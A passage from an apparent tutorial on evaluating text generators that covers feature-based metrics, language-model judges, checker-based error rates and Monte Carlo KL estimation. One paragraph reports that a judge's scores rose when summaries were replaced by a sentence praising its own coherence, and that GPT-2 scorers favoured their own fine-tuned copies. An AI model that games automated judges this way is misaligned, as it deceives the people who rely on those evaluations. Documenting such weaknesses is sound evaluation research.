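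Much of the disagreement comes from the features. Franca and Tong combined four distance measures with five text encoders, the networks that turn text into features. When the encoder was fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically (average correlation 0.97). Changing the encoder moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. Reporting several distances based on the same encoder therefore adds very little information.

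### Language models as judges

Franca and Tong also asked four language models to choose the better of two texts, showing each pair in both orders. MiniMax-M3 picked neither text 93% of the time, which made its ratings almost useless. The table shows the ratings from Nemotron, a 550-billion-parameter model that picked neither text 22% of the time.

To check the judges, nine people made 300 comparisons between 35-word openings of texts. Nemotron's ranking of the twelve trained generators correlated at 0.67 with theirs. With only twelve generators, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. People rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text, which suggests 35 words are too few to reveal incoherence that develops later.

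Across the same twelve generators, generative perplexity has a correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking from the published ratings, practically the same as the Nemotron judge. MAUVE's correlation is only 0.39, far below the 0.95 in its original tests, though MAUVE also penalises missing variety, which raters can't see in a pair of openings. Nemotron's clear advantage over generative perplexity is in recognising word lists as nonsense.

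Automated judges also have weaknesses. Tianxing He and colleagues tested UniEval, which scores a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it. When they replaced every summary with a sentence that described itself as coherent, consistent and relevant, the average score rose from 0.864 to 0.905. In the same study, small and medium GPT-2 models used as scorers gave the best scores to text from fine-tuned copies of themselves rather than to text from a larger model. Automated judges also miss repetition across texts, as does any metric that scores each text separately.

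### Counting errors with a checker

A parser can test whether a string follows a grammar, a calculator can check a sum, and a test suite can run generated code. The incoherence rate is then simply the share of samples that fail. If k of N independent samples fail, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat a = \frac{k}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{N}}$$

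With 2,000 samples, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a rate of 50% and 0.22 percentage points for a rate of 1%. Rare errors need much larger samples. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the rate takes about 9,900 samples for a rate of 1% and about a million for a rate of 0.01%.

The formula doesn't work when no sample fails, because it gives a standard error of zero. In that case, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The autoregressive models of Feng and colleagues made no errors in 2,000 sequences, so their error rate could have been as high as about 0.15%. Answers to the same prompt tend to fail together, so they give less information about the failure rate than the same number of answers to different prompts.

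Checkers make mistakes, so the share of texts a checker rejects can differ from the generator's true error rate. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good texts and misses 10% of bad ones. If it rejects 3% of a generator's output, the generator's true error rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Running the checker on real text known to be correct shows how often it rejects good texts.

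A measured error rate also gives a minimum for forward KL, by the exact formula derived earlier, but it doesn't measure coverage. For an autoregressive model with truncated sampling, one part of coverage is just as easy to measure. Replaying held-out real texts through the model shows how many contain a token that the sampler would have excluded. The fraction that do estimates the share of real text the sampler can never produce, and its standard error is calculated the same way.

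### Estimating KL between two models

In distillation, and in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, both distributions are language models, so a program can compute the probability of any text under each. The sum over all texts is still far too long to compute, so developers usually estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. To estimate KL(Q‖P), the program draws M texts from Q and averages the log ratio:

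$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{Q(x_m)}{P(x_m)}$$

To estimate KL(P‖Q), one draws M texts from P and averages log(P(x)/Q(x)), which inverts the ratio used for KL(Q‖P). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that this estimate is correct on average and that its variance is proportional to 1/M. But it can vary a great deal and even be negative, although a KL divergence never is.

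The earlier example of a model that starts 1% of its 100-token texts with a wrong token and then writes gibberish shows how this happens. Here P is a second model that gives those bad texts the same tiny probabilities as before. Forward KL is easy to estimate because practically every text drawn from P has the same log ratio, 0.01 nats. Reverse KL is 10 nats, averaged over good texts with a log ratio of −0.01 and bad ones with a log ratio of almost 1,000. A sample of 100 texts contains no bad ones 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of −0.01. Even with 10,000 texts, the standard error is about 1 nat.

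Amini and colleagues reduce the variance by replacing part of the sampling with an exact calculation. For each prefix of a sampled text, their method computes the full KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, instead of using only the sampled token. The result is still correct on average, never negative and never more variable than the simple estimate. In the example, a sample without gibberish would give 0.15 nats instead of −0.01, because the calculation includes the risk of a wrong first token. It would still miss the other 9.8 nats, which appear only when a sample contains gibberish.

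A popular alternative adds P(x)/Q(x) − 1 to each log ratio, which also prevents negative estimates. But its variance can be unbounded, because the added term is very large when the program draws a text that is much more likely under P than under Q.

### Which measure to use

Franca and Tong recommend reporting a judge's ratings, checks on variety within and between texts, and several distribution measures that rely on different features. They also suggest testing any new metric on meaningless word lists, which it should rank last. The best main measure depends on the purpose.

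| Purpose | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting or compressing real text | Exact perplexity | How implausible the generator's errors are |
| Answers that must be correct | Error rate from a checker | Valid answers that the generator never gives |
| Setting a truncation threshold | Share of held-out texts the sampler excludes | Nonsense that remains possible |
| Matching a student to its teacher | Monte Carlo KL in both directions | Errors that the teacher also makes |
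| Readable prose | Blind comparisons by people or a tested judge | Repetition across texts |
| Variety like that of real writing | Coverage side of MAUVE's curve, with several encoders | Anything the features don't record |
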